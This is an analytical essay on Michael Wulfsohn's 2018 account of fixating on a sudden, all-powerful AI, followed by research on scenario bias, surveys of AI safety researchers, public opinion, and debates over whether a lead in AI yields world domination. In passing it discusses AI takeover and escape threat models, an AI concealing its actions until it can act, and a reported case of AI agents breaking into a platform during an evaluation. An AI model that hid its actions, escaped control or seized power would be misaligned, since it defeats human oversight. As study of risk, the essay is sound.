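# "The Tyranny of the God Scenario": Michael Wulfsohn's essay on fixating on a single all-powerful AI

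## What Wulfsohn's essay says

In *The tyranny of the god scenario* (2018), a short essay for the blog of the research group AI Impacts, Michael Wulfsohn described his fixation on a possible future that he considered unlikely. In this future, which he called the "god scenario", a superintelligent machine suddenly arrives and holds complete power over humanity. Most of the essay is a personal account of how the fixation began and how he overcame it. The rest is a tentative warning to people who work on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm.

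AI Impacts studies when human-level AI might arrive and what would follow. According to AI Impacts, Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it in 2014. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, and is part of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Its research questions include how fast AI will improve near the human level and how much notice people would have of a disruptive change. AI Impacts lists Wulfsohn as a past contributor. He wrote *Friendly AI as a global public good* for the AI Impacts blog in 2016, two years before this essay appeared there. That line of research was one of the things that changed his mind, as discussed below.

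### The terms

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so capability rises very fast. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and writers call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

The word "singleton" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defined it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A singleton could be a machine, but also a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a moral code that spread everywhere and enforced itself. It could contain many independent agents with different goals,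 as a liberal democracy does.

A decisive strategic advantage is a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, writes that the holder of such an advantage may or may not use it to form a singleton. She adds that a project gains one if the gap between it and its rivals is big enough, and that a faster takeoff widens the gap. She also notes that great capability is not enough, because a very capable AI does not act as one strategic unit if different parties control its many copies. In a multipolar outcome, several states, companies or AI systems hold advanced AI and none dominates the rest.

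### The scenario and its hold on him

Wulfsohn opens with his former belief that an all-powerful AI would arrive suddenly, through an intelligence explosion, and probably within a few decades. He expected its abilities to exceed those of humans in ways they could neither imagine nor counter, and he thought it would have complete power over humanity. If all this is right, humanity's most important task is to solve what he calls the value alignment problem, which means giving the AI goals that fit human values before it arrives. The result would be salvation, extinction "or worse".

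Each part of the God scenario can fail without the others, as in the alternatives that Wulfsohn says he neglected. Human-level AI might take hundreds of years, so the machine would not come soon. Progress from human level to superintelligence might be slow, so superintelligence would not arrive suddenly. People might gain direct control over their superintelligent invention, so it would have no power of its own over them.

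If asked, Wulfsohn would have put the probability of the god scenario at "certainly much less than 50%". He also remembers being surprised that he could not rule out any of its key components. These recollections are consistent, because the components are less likely to all hold together than to hold individually. To use invented figures, if each of the four components had a 70% chance and they were independent, the whole scenario would have a chance of about 24%. Someone who checks the components one at a time and finds each plausible can easily come away feeling that the whole scenario is plausible too.

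Wulfsohn confesses to a gap between that estimate and where his thoughts went. He could override the scenario's influence when he needed to judge probabilities soberly, but the rest of the time it affected where his mind drifted, which topics he had ideas about and what he felt like doing with his day. He "paid lip service" to the alternatives and admits that he did not want them to be valid. Giving an unlikely outcome a great deal of thought can be reasonable if the stakes are high enough, so the gap alone doesn't prove he made a mistake, but not wanting the alternatives to be valid is harder to defend.

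Wulfsohn gives several reasons why he fixated on the scenario. He likes science fiction, which made the scenario easy to imagine and think through, though for a while the association also led him to tell himself that it surely could not be right. He values intelligence for reasons he calls probably more emotional than logical, and his self-esteem depends on it. The idea terrified him at first, and a funny video of a dog barking at its reflection became a grim analogy for how helpless humans might one day be. It also thrilled him, much as Superman's powers thrill an audience. Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking had voiced concern. He gets satisfaction from working on whatever he thinks is humanity's most important problem, so he found it hard to ignore a candidate this big. The scenario's outlandishness made him more reluctant, because he had always dismissed doomsday theories and he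 hesitated to raise this one with people who might think less of his judgement.

His profession also played a part, since it had accustomed him to improbable but significant threats and to expected-value arguments, which multiply the size of an outcome by its probability. He does not say what the profession was, but an Oxford economist of the same name, probably the same man, mentions on his personal website that he used to work as an actuary. His profession is the only cause on the list that gives a reason to pay attention to an unlikely event, as engaging prose and a taste for science fiction have no bearing on whether an all-powerful AI will arrive.

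The prose came from the blog post where he first learned about superintelligence. He names the blog, Wait But Why (2015), but not the post, which was probably one of the two Tim Urban wrote there on AI. In the second, Urban argues that speeding up a chimpanzee's brain thousands of times would not give it human-level intelligence, because it lacks the human brain's modules for language, long-term planning and abstract reasoning. A chimpanzee can become familiar with a skyscraper without ever grasping that people built it. Urban then pictures intelligence as a staircase and puts a machine two steps above humans, as far above them as they are above chimpanzees. In an intelligence explosion, he writes, a machine might take years to climb one step from the chimpanzee's level, but perhaps only hours to climb a step once it is two steps above humans, and at ten steps above them it might climb four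 steps every second.

The same post cites a 2013 survey of hundreds of AI experts by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom. The median respondent gave only a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 75% chance that it would follow within thirty. A reader who remembered the staircase better than the survey would have ended up about where Wulfsohn did, giving a fast jump a low probability if asked but otherwise picturing it vividly.

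### How the hold loosened

Wulfsohn believes that his research on AI safety as a global public good was a major factor in his change of mind. A global public good benefits every country but tends to be undersupplied because no world authority can make countries provide it. The research required him to think concretely about other scenarios, and they became more prominent in his mind as he did. He also began to suspect that he could contribute more in those futures. That made him want them to be more likely, and the danger of the god scenario strengthened the wish. He concedes that the wish "may or may not" have influenced his view of the probabilities.

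Mainstream opinion also moderated Wulfsohn's view. A special report on AI in *The Economist* helped, even though he disagreed with most of its arguments against taking existential risk from AI seriously. So did effective altruists' work on different possible futures, and conversations with Grace, the economist Robin Hanson and others during his time with AI Impacts. Musk was promoting brain-computer interfaces, and OpenAI was pursuing goals that did not seem to address the god scenario directly. Wulfsohn could either decide that both were misguided or think harder about what else might happen.

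Some of these influences are no better as evidence than the ones that first drew him to the scenario. He let go of it partly because Musk, whose worry had helped make it compelling, was busy with something else. His talks with Grace and Hanson are better evidence, since by his account they added to his knowledge and let him imagine a wider range of outcomes. But the essay does not argue that the god scenario is improbable. Wulfsohn writes that he does not know how likely it is, and that nobody can know for sure with the information available. He still calls it "a real possibility" for which people should "assiduously prepare".

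### What he says about the field

Only the last part of the essay is about people other than Wulfsohn. He believes that the AI safety community "probably includes many people" who feel or once felt the scenario's pull, and that this "may be having some effects", of which he suggests three.

Wulfsohn writes that a bias many people share could cause errors in decisions throughout the field, but he immediately adds that he has "no basis to conclude" that it has done so among effective altruists. His own case suggests looking for such errors in people's choice of topics and use of time, since the scenario distorted both for him. A check on people's stated probabilities would miss these errors.

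He also sees a public relations risk. Many people find the god scenario bizarre or off-putting, and a field preoccupied with it could polarise opinion or, at worst, open a rift with the rest of society. That could make it harder to win support from policymakers, who find it easier to back a cause that resonates with the public. Policymakers can fund and regulate AI safety, and are probably needed for international coordination to prevent an arms race.

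The remaining effect is a benefit. The scenario creates enthusiasm, which brings people and attention to AI safety and existential risk. Wulfsohn himself was drawn in by other people's excitement. If the field talked less about the god scenario, it could lose some recruits, whatever else it might gain.

Wulfsohn's only evidence for this is his own recollection, and he treats it that way, closing by asking readers to describe their own experience to add "a few more data points". Heninger and Johnson (2023) use the essay less carefully in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, another AI Impacts post. They cite it in a note to the remark that the possibility of superintelligence "probably takes up too much of our thinking", where "our" refers to humanity. Wulfsohn had described only his own thinking about a sudden and all-powerful machine, which is a narrower idea than superintelligence.

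### The replies under the essay

Wulfsohn's views on what might happen instead are mostly in the comments on AI Impacts' older site, where he answered readers' questions. The newer copy of the essay on Substack has no comments.

One reader asked which other scenarios worried him most. Wulfsohn replied that his point had more to do with the effects on his thinking than with his assessment of the risks. He could now consider other futures without each of them leading him back to an AI singleton. As one example, he wrote that a takeoff could easily be slow enough that no singleton would form, and that this starts to seem likely once one pictures the problems that usually delay a new technology. These two sentences are the closest he comes to an argument about likelihood. In them he favors the outside view, which judges a case by the record of similar cases, over the inside view, which reasons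 from the details of the case itself.

Another example is that intelligence might involve little more than what the human brain already does, so that the main improvements would come from scaling up, with better memory and faster thought. When a reader doubted that humans could be so near the limit, Wulfsohn clarified that he expected much more powerful minds to be possible. His question was whether a higher quality of intelligence would open up concepts that a human could never understand in any amount of time, as animals can never understand mathematics. He called this "situation A", and the alternative, in which a human brain could understand anything given enough time, "situation B". He wrote that nobody can yet know which is true, but that after he first read about superintelligence his thoughts "all lived in situation A", which Urban's chimpanzee example also assumes.

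Situation B removes less danger than it may seem to. Wait But Why describes a machine that thinks like a human but a million times faster, so it gets through a decade of human thought in about five minutes. People might eventually understand such a machine's plan, but far too late to stop it. Situation B would at least let them study its reasoning afterwards, or check it beforehand if they could make the machine wait.

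A machine's power may be limited in either situation. Heninger and Johnson point out that small uncertainties grow exponentially in chaotic systems, so no amount of intelligence yields reliable long-range prediction. Detailed weather simulations, for example, become useless after about ten days. If parts of human behaviour are chaotic in the same way, which they think likely but have not established, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely and for long. This is relevant to the "complete power" in Wulfsohn's scenario, which he never examines at length.

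Wulfsohn worries most about the future he thinks most likely, in which humans keep control of AI and several world powers gain advanced capabilities at effectively the same time. Existing institutions and power structures largely survive, "along with all their problems". When a reader asked which of those problems AI would make worse, Wulfsohn answered that he was not claiming it would worsen any, only that without a singleton, today's key problems might remain the key problems.

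The problem Wulfsohn thinks about most is that the world has about 200 independent countries and nobody able to enforce rules on all of them. Better coordination could prevent wars more reliably, supply global public goods such as AI safety research and cuts in carbon emissions, and end the worst poverty. Much of this overlaps with Bostrom's case for a good singleton, which could stop arms races and other contests that independent powers cannot stop by themselves. Wulfsohn allows that a benevolent, democratic world government might be a good eventual result, and by Bostrom's definition that could be a singleton too. So he objects to the picture of a machine taking over, and hardly to unified authority itself.

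He adds that an authoritarian world government would be horrific. Bostrom's note explains why a bad singleton would be worse than a bad state. When one state among many goes bad, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it or intervene, and better-run societies offer a model for reform. Under a bad singleton none of these protections would exist, and with good enough surveillance it might last for ever. Bostrom nevertheless thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton of some kind. Wulfsohn made no such forecast, but noted that a hundred years earlier there had been no United Nations or European Union, and that further progress was not inevitable.

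## Whether one vivid scenario crowded out the others

### What imagining an event does to judgement

People tend to think an event likelier once they have imagined it. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this on 97 undergraduates before the American presidential election of 1976. Some imagined Jimmy Carter winning and others Gerald Ford. Those who imagined Carter winning rated his chances higher. In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major post-season game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's record. Carroll attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

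A detailed story can also seem more likely than a more general claim that covers it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. The geometric mean estimates were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. Both events together cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but the invasion gave the suspension a cause, which made it easier to believe. Similarly, 245 students gave a 2.2% chance to a flood that drowned over 1,000 people somewhere in North America, and a 3.1% chance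 to such a flood following a Californian earthquake.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination but misleading as the main tool for estimating probabilities. Scenarios make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable outcome that could come about in many unlikely ways. The god scenario is such a series of steps, but the possibility that something else happens is not, so it may feel less likely than it is.

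Bostrom had a similar suspicion, which he called "good-story bias" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He reasoned that if films, television and novels shape people's sense of which futures are realistic, people will overrate the futures that make good stories and should shift some of their belief towards boring ones. He offered this as a supposition, without experimental evidence. It's also unclear whether this bias would make people overrate or underrate the God scenario, because a machine that nobody can resist partly resembles both of his examples. His overrated future is one in which human heroes repel monsters or robot warriors, and his underrated one is sudden extinction without warning.

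Wulfsohn cites none of this work, and it only partly fits his case. The students and forecasters gave higher probabilities to what they had pictured, whereas he gave the god scenario a low probability but thought about it constantly. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* hints at how someone can do both. When 147 students estimated what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the higher figure to the second, smaller group. When another 159 students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, only 31% made this mistake. The extra question helped many students judge correctly, much as Wulfsohn could override the scenario's influence when someone asked him for a rational assessment.

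*Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, a paper in *Psychological Science*, comes closer to what he describes. It proposes that people attach more weight to an unlikely event when they can easily imagine examples of it. In two experiments with written murder cases, when mock jurors could easily imagine other people who would also match the DNA, they took the defendant's claim of a coincidental match more seriously. But the weight a juror gives to a possibility during a trial differs from the influence an idea has on someone's working life.

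If the scenario draws researchers' attention without changing the probabilities they state, a survey of their beliefs cannot detect the effect. Detecting it requires comparing what they believe with what they work on.

### Beliefs and work in the field

The best early evidence for such a comparison comes from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021). In August 2020, Clarke and his colleagues wrote to 135 researchers at the leading organisations in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, meaning one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, and then say how likely each of several scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenario labelled "Superintelligence", in which a single AI with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of complete world domination, is a version of the god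 scenario that ends badly.

The median estimate for each of the five named scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%. These scenarios were "Superintelligence", a failure involving many influence-seeking AIs, a gradual loss of influence to AIs with the wrong goals, war, and deliberate misuse. "Other scenarios" got the highest median, 20%. Opinions varied widely. The middle half of the answers for "Superintelligence" ran from 5% to 20%, and every scenario got 70% or more from at least one respondent. Most respondents weren't confident in their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

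Yet Clarke and colleagues write that the "Superintelligence" scenario had received "far more scrutiny than the others". If Wulfsohn's experience was common, one would expect this combination of equal probability and unequal scrutiny. Higher stakes can't easily explain the extra scrutiny, because every scenario in the survey ends in an existential catastrophe. But the alternatives may have received less scrutiny because they were newer. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described the original risk scenarios, and almost all the alternatives had become prominent only in the four years or so before the survey. A single machine with a single goal may also be easier to analyse than a war among states. And the remark about scrutiny is an informed impression, since nobody counted papers, grants or working hours for the survey.

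Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. Some may have fixated on the scenario at first, as Wulfsohn did, and later stopped. Clarke and colleagues suggest another possibility, that respondents had come to think some other catastrophe would happen first, without finding a fast takeoff any less plausible. The estimates are also shares of one total, so anyone who learns of a new way for AI to cause a catastrophe and takes it seriously has to lower the share of something else.

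By February 2026 some of the field's leaders wanted to move resources. The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees whether the field should put more or less into various risks "on the current margin". Answers ranged from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Among the 59 attendees who agreed to have their answers published, the average was +0.78 for AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power and perhaps set up a permanent authoritarian state. The average was −0.14 for misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control for goals of their own. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Almost all of the slight lean against work on misaligned takeover came from respondents whose median estimate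 for AGI's arrival was after 2032. Those who expected AGI sooner leaned towards putting more resources into that work.

One critic replied that the organisers had invited people who largely shared one outlook, and that prominent members of that group had promoted human takeover in memos on the reading list. He also thought the question was confusing. Some attendees might have taken it to mean that the field should grow, and voted for more of everything. Others might have assumed a fixed budget and so had to give something a negative score. An organiser agreed that the guests were a selected group but doubted that the memos had swayed them much, because attendees' votes had soon decided which memos were most prominent and many people had probably answered before reading any.

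Even without these problems, the −0.14 would be weak evidence about the god scenario. A misaligned takeover need not involve a single AI, and one scenario in the 2020 survey involves many influence-seeking AIs. The score is also a judgement about additional effort, so a person could think misaligned takeover the gravest danger and still vote for less because so many people already work on it. The +0.78 is more informative because it suggests that these leaders thought the field had given too little attention to one of the futures in which humans remain in charge of AI, a kind of future Wulfsohn had also neglected.

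In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind say that safety and alignment research has mostly concerned individual AI systems and has assumed that AGI will eventually arrive as one "monolithic" system. The methods they list include training a model on human feedback, training it on written principles, and monitoring its written reasoning for signs of trouble. They say the possibility that general capability will first appear in groups of cooperating agents has "received far less attention".

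This is a fair description of those methods, but an interest in all-powerful machines isn't needed to explain them. A company that sells a chatbot has to make it behave, whatever the company believes about the future. None of the methods requires the AI to arrive suddenly or to hold complete power over anyone. Tomašev and colleagues are also recommending their own framework, and their main argument for it is that groups of agents have been neglected. Their evidence shows that researchers study AI systems one at a time, which could leave the field badly prepared for several futures but is different from Wulfsohn's fixation on a single all-powerful AI.

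### What insiders believed and outsiders thought they believed

Soon after the essay appeared, a commenter suggested that it described a "common-knowledge problem". The commenter wrote that most people who worked on existential risk from AI did not believe in an extreme version of the god scenario, and that those who did were mostly associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, though not everyone there believed in it. In the commenter's view, many people at the edges of the field, especially in the effective altruism and rationalist communities, did not realise this.

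The 2020 survey supports the first half of this. Three quarters of the answers gave the "Superintelligence" scenario a probability of 20% or less, even assuming that AI had already caused a catastrophe. But the survey came two years after the comment, and opinions may have changed in between. It also covered only professional researchers, so it cannot show what people at the edges thought the professionals believed.

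The objection misses part of Wulfsohn's point. He did not think the scenario was probable either, but it still shaped his days, and a field full of people like him would pass the commenter's test. The objection does suggest another way for the scenario to crowd out others, even if the experts have no bias. Newcomers choose what to study partly based on what they think the field is about, and if they have mostly heard about a sudden, all-powerful machine, they will prepare to work on that. Another reader commented under the essay that he had focused almost exclusively on the god scenario "for quite a while", probably because he had come to the subject through Yudkowsky's writings.

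The same commenter wrote that people had not made enough effort to describe credible alternatives, but added that most of these also seemed to carry a large existential risk and to have "similar technical and societal solution paths". If so, the imbalance does little harm, because learning how to give one all-powerful AI safe goals would also teach us something useful about a world with a thousand weaker ones, even if the god scenario never happens. The argument is weakest where the danger does not come from an AI's goals. An AI that faithfully obeys a would-be dictator makes a human takeover easier, and this was the risk to which the summit's attendees most wanted to move resources. I think how much the imbalance matters depends mainly on whether solutions carry over between scenarios, and we can't learn that from a survey of probabilities.

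### How the public reacts

Wulfsohn also feared that talk of the god scenario would strike many people as bizarre, divide opinion and make AI safety harder for policymakers to support. Some of this came true. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), an article on how people assess extreme risks in public, reports that the editors of *Nature* told their readers in 2023 to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday", and that the *Washington Post* quoted critics who found such claims closer to religion than to research. Even so, the issue had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street, and in November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park.

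Critics like the *Nature* editors worry that talk of a future catastrophe draws concern away from present harms, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants, most American and the rest British. Each participant read five headlines about AI's existential risks, five about its immediate harms, five about its benefits, or, in the control group, none. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall, and it stayed higher than concern about existential ones. The one sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where participants who read the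 existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it.

So the headlines did not backfire on average, though they may have put off a minority of people. The experiments also measured concern, and it is easier to stay concerned about two things at once than to give time or money to both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly argues that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but does not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

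In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages about AI and asked them to pick the most and least compelling in each. Of the six themes the 18 messages covered, jobs ranked as the most compelling and existential risk as the least. The method only ranks messages against each other, so it cannot show that the existential risk messages repelled anyone, and the researchers work for campaign and policy groups that wanted a strategy. Wulfsohn wrote only that the god scenario's strong appeal is not universal. Trippenbach and colleagues go further and suggest that people in AI safety are unusual in being able to engage with warnings of mortal danger.

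Describing a real event seems to help persuade people. In focus groups for Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), people at first dismissed catastrophic risks as conjecture. The researchers then replaced references to Elon Musk and the heads of two AI companies with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into one company's platform for sharing AI models during a cybersecurity evaluation. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and the researchers report a "sizable persuasive effect". The incident looked little like the god scenario, since the agents gained no power over humanity.

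Two smaller studies tested how people respond to talk of superintelligence itself. In a pilot study, Wilson had people read a three-minute article about it. Afterwards, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers 89 people who attended a talk on superintelligence at Harvard. The share who agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Because 93% already agreed before the talk, these results provide little evidence about whether such talk alienates sceptics.

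There is little sign so far of the polarisation Wulfsohn feared. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, start from the premise that AI has not become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of which regulations people prefer, left-leaning and right-leaning respondents differed only modestly over whether governments or companies should set the rules. The clearest partisan gap is over the more ordinary risk of losing work. In an early 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 50% of employed Democrats and 32% of employed Republicans worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI.

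*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June poll of 1,007 likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, found that 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Majorities in both parties preferred binding oversight to the alternatives offered. That should reassure policymakers who wonder whether the cause resonates, although such support can be shallow. Trippenbach and colleagues report that when people in five countries ranked the world's problems in June 2025, they put AI below war, climate change and unemployment. The poll also doesn't show that voters have accepted the god scenario, since someone who expects many powerful systems, with no single one in control, would want an off switch just as much.

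## Whether a lead in AI can become power over everyone else

Wulfsohn's essay does not explain how a machine would come to dominate everyone. In the usual explanation, one project gets ahead of its rivals and its AI speeds up the project's research, so the gap grows until the project could dominate the world. The project, or an AI that has escaped its control, then uses that ability.

### The length of takeoff and the size of the lead

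In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom compares the length of takeoff with the usual gap between rival projects. Grace reports that in his historical examples, the leader was between a few months and a few years ahead. If takeoff lasts a week, a project with such a lead will probably have a superintelligence before anyone else has started takeoff. If takeoff lasts thirty years, a rival one year behind goes through it at nearly the same time as the leader. If takeoff takes an intermediate length of time, a rival may begin its own before the leader's has finished, but if progress keeps accelerating, the rival could still be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence.

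Bostrom expected that large powers that saw an intelligence explosion coming might monitor the leading projects or take them over. These powers could easily watch a very large project, but they might miss a small one that had worked in secret from the start. A small project could succeed if most of the necessary insights were already public and a few people could put them together.

He also thought a superintelligence would be more likely than a group of people to turn a decisive advantage into a singleton, partly because people are averse to risk. The United States faced a similar choice when it alone had practical atomic weapons. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, a blog post on the history of the concept, recounts that senior officers argued for a preventive war against the Soviet Union, but that the idea never got past a strategy exercise. President Eisenhower objected that there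 "just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets", a concern that might not deter a machine. Grace pointed out that the United States was already a large part of the world, and that any small group within the bomb project would have found it hard to dominate anyone.

### Why a small project might not pull away

Christiano's main objection, in a guest section of Grace's post, was that the leader would probably be too small. New technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime alliance. A small group with a technical advantage still does research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless the advantage is enormous. He calculated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become roughly 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

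One reader replied that the team need not match the whole economy, since it could aim to control the world's armies or steal what others produce. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought a government was more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal from the rest of the world without serious consequences. His arithmetic depends on the budget, since a company that spent $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold jump to reach the same output.

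In an essay of February 2018, two months before Wulfsohn's, Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. He called this a "slow" takeoff, but it would be extremely fast by current standards, since output growing at about 3% a year takes more than twenty years to double. He reasoned that developers will have a slightly worse AI before they have an incredibly powerful one, and that the slightly worse one will already be transforming the economy and the military. The developer of the first superintelligence would therefore have rivals with systems nearly as good.

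Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a system with 95% of the technology may have far less than 95% of the effect. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain's design but have had far less than a tenth of humanity's impact on the world. Similarly, an AI that can hide 95% of what it does has reason to wait, whereas one that can hide everything has reason to act. Christiano had already argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, so their uselessness is weak evidence about a technology that people make more useful at every stage. His argument is good for abilities that customers pay for, but weaker for abilities like concealment, which nobody is trying to improve step by step.

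AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) looks at sudden jumps in the history of technology, measuring each by how many years of progress at the earlier rate happened at once. Jumps of more than ten years appeared to be rare, and the researchers had verified only about five. They wrote that a decisive strategic advantage arguably requires a large jump, so the case for planning around such an advantage depends on how likely a large jump is.

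AI Impacts then reviewed reasons why AI might be an exception, including the intelligence explosion. The researchers replied that feedback loops are common, but very few run fast enough and far enough to dominate events. They called the question open and said they would change their minds if they saw a strong reason to expect an unusually fast and persistent loop.

### Kokotajlo's thirty-year lead

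In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument a slogan he had heard from Christiano, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He tried to show that one project could win even then, and gave a chance of at least 30% that a single AI project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world.

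Wulfsohn began with war, claiming that several times in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the entire world as it had been 30 years earlier. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, but one that had done so could have dominated them. He reasoned that if progress runs 10 times faster, a 3-year lead should be enough, and at 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 years, or less than four months.

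Kokotajlo used a toy model to explain how a project could get that far ahead. Each project publishes or hoards the ideas it discovers, and can use its own hoard as well as everything public. The project with the biggest hoard can lead even if the rest of the world discovers far more in total. He expected research to speed up much more than leaks and spying, because people and institutions would still be what they are today. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial machinery secret, but a whole economy leaks far more secrets than one company. Investors could also support a secretive project for years, as Google's parent company had supported the loss-making DeepMind.

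Wulfsohn imagined a one-year lead that shrinks to six months during takeoff, and mistakenly equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the industrial era. His own multipliers give 5 to 50 years, so the lead would reach his 30-year threshold only if progress were at least 60 times faster than in the industrial era.

Kokotajlo found a more serious mistake himself. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), he wrote that he had confused two measures of a lead. One is the number of ideas that the leader has and its rival lacks. The other is the clock-time lead, which is how long the rival would need to reach the leader's current position.

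Suppose the world produces 100 ideas a year and the leader has hoarded 300 that nobody else has, which gives it a 3-year lead. If the world speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, that lead shrinks to about 0.3 years, even though the leader still has all 300 ideas. A 3-year lead would now take 3,000 hoarded ideas, as many as a 30-year lead took at the old pace. Faster progress reduced the number of years of lead that Kokotajlo's leader needed, but not the number of ideas.

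Kokotajlo compared two projects that share none of their discoveries to identical cars accelerating up a ramp onto a motorway. The distance between the cars grows, but a car that entered the ramp three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead at the top. If nine tenths of the leader's progress comes from public discoveries, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance grows slightly, but the lead in seconds shrinks a lot. Keeping a 3-year lead through a takeoff is then almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

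A reader suggested that the title still held, since a slow takeoff can lead to a decisive advantage. Kokotajlo agreed about the title but thought the argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because this effect works more strongly against any single leader when progress is more widely spread. He still believed a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, since leaks and spying would lag behind research.

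He also thought a single corporation could probably gain power over everyone else if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. With the same invented figures, this depends heavily on the pace of research. The company has 300 hoarded ideas and needs 2,700 more. If it leaks nothing and its rivals publish everything, it needs nine years at 10 times the old pace, discovering 300 ideas a year, and about eleven months at 100 times the old pace. So a 30% share gives a company a real chance at the top of Christiano's range but very little at the bottom, unless its share grows along the way.

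To Kokotajlo's surprise, Christiano had already agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted only that a company could do it. Kokotajlo answered that he pictured a company taking over the American government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, rather than fighting it. He thought this would probably happen after the company's own AIs had taken over the company. By then he was also less interested in decisive advantages than in points of no return, which can come long before anyone rules the world.

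His later scenario, *AI 2027*, published with four co-authors in April 2025, follows a fictional American company that automates its own research while a Chinese rival, helped by a stolen model, stays only months behind. Although the takeoff is very fast, in one of the two endings the company's AI still makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and the two take over together.

### From being ahead to being in charge

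Even a state with a very large lead in AI would have to overcome its opponents' nuclear weapons. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) find two conditions that someone must assume to believe that the first state with a superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage. The AI must improve military power so fast that other states can't build their own in time to keep up, and it must stop a nuclear-armed opponent from credibly threatening to retaliate. The United States might win an all-out war with China today, they write, but it will not risk losing a major city to do so. An AI that made American forces ten times better at everything except preventing nuclear retaliation would leave that threat in place. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes a superintelligence would meet both conditions should also consider a race to build one extremely dangerous, but they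 do not argue that it would meet either.

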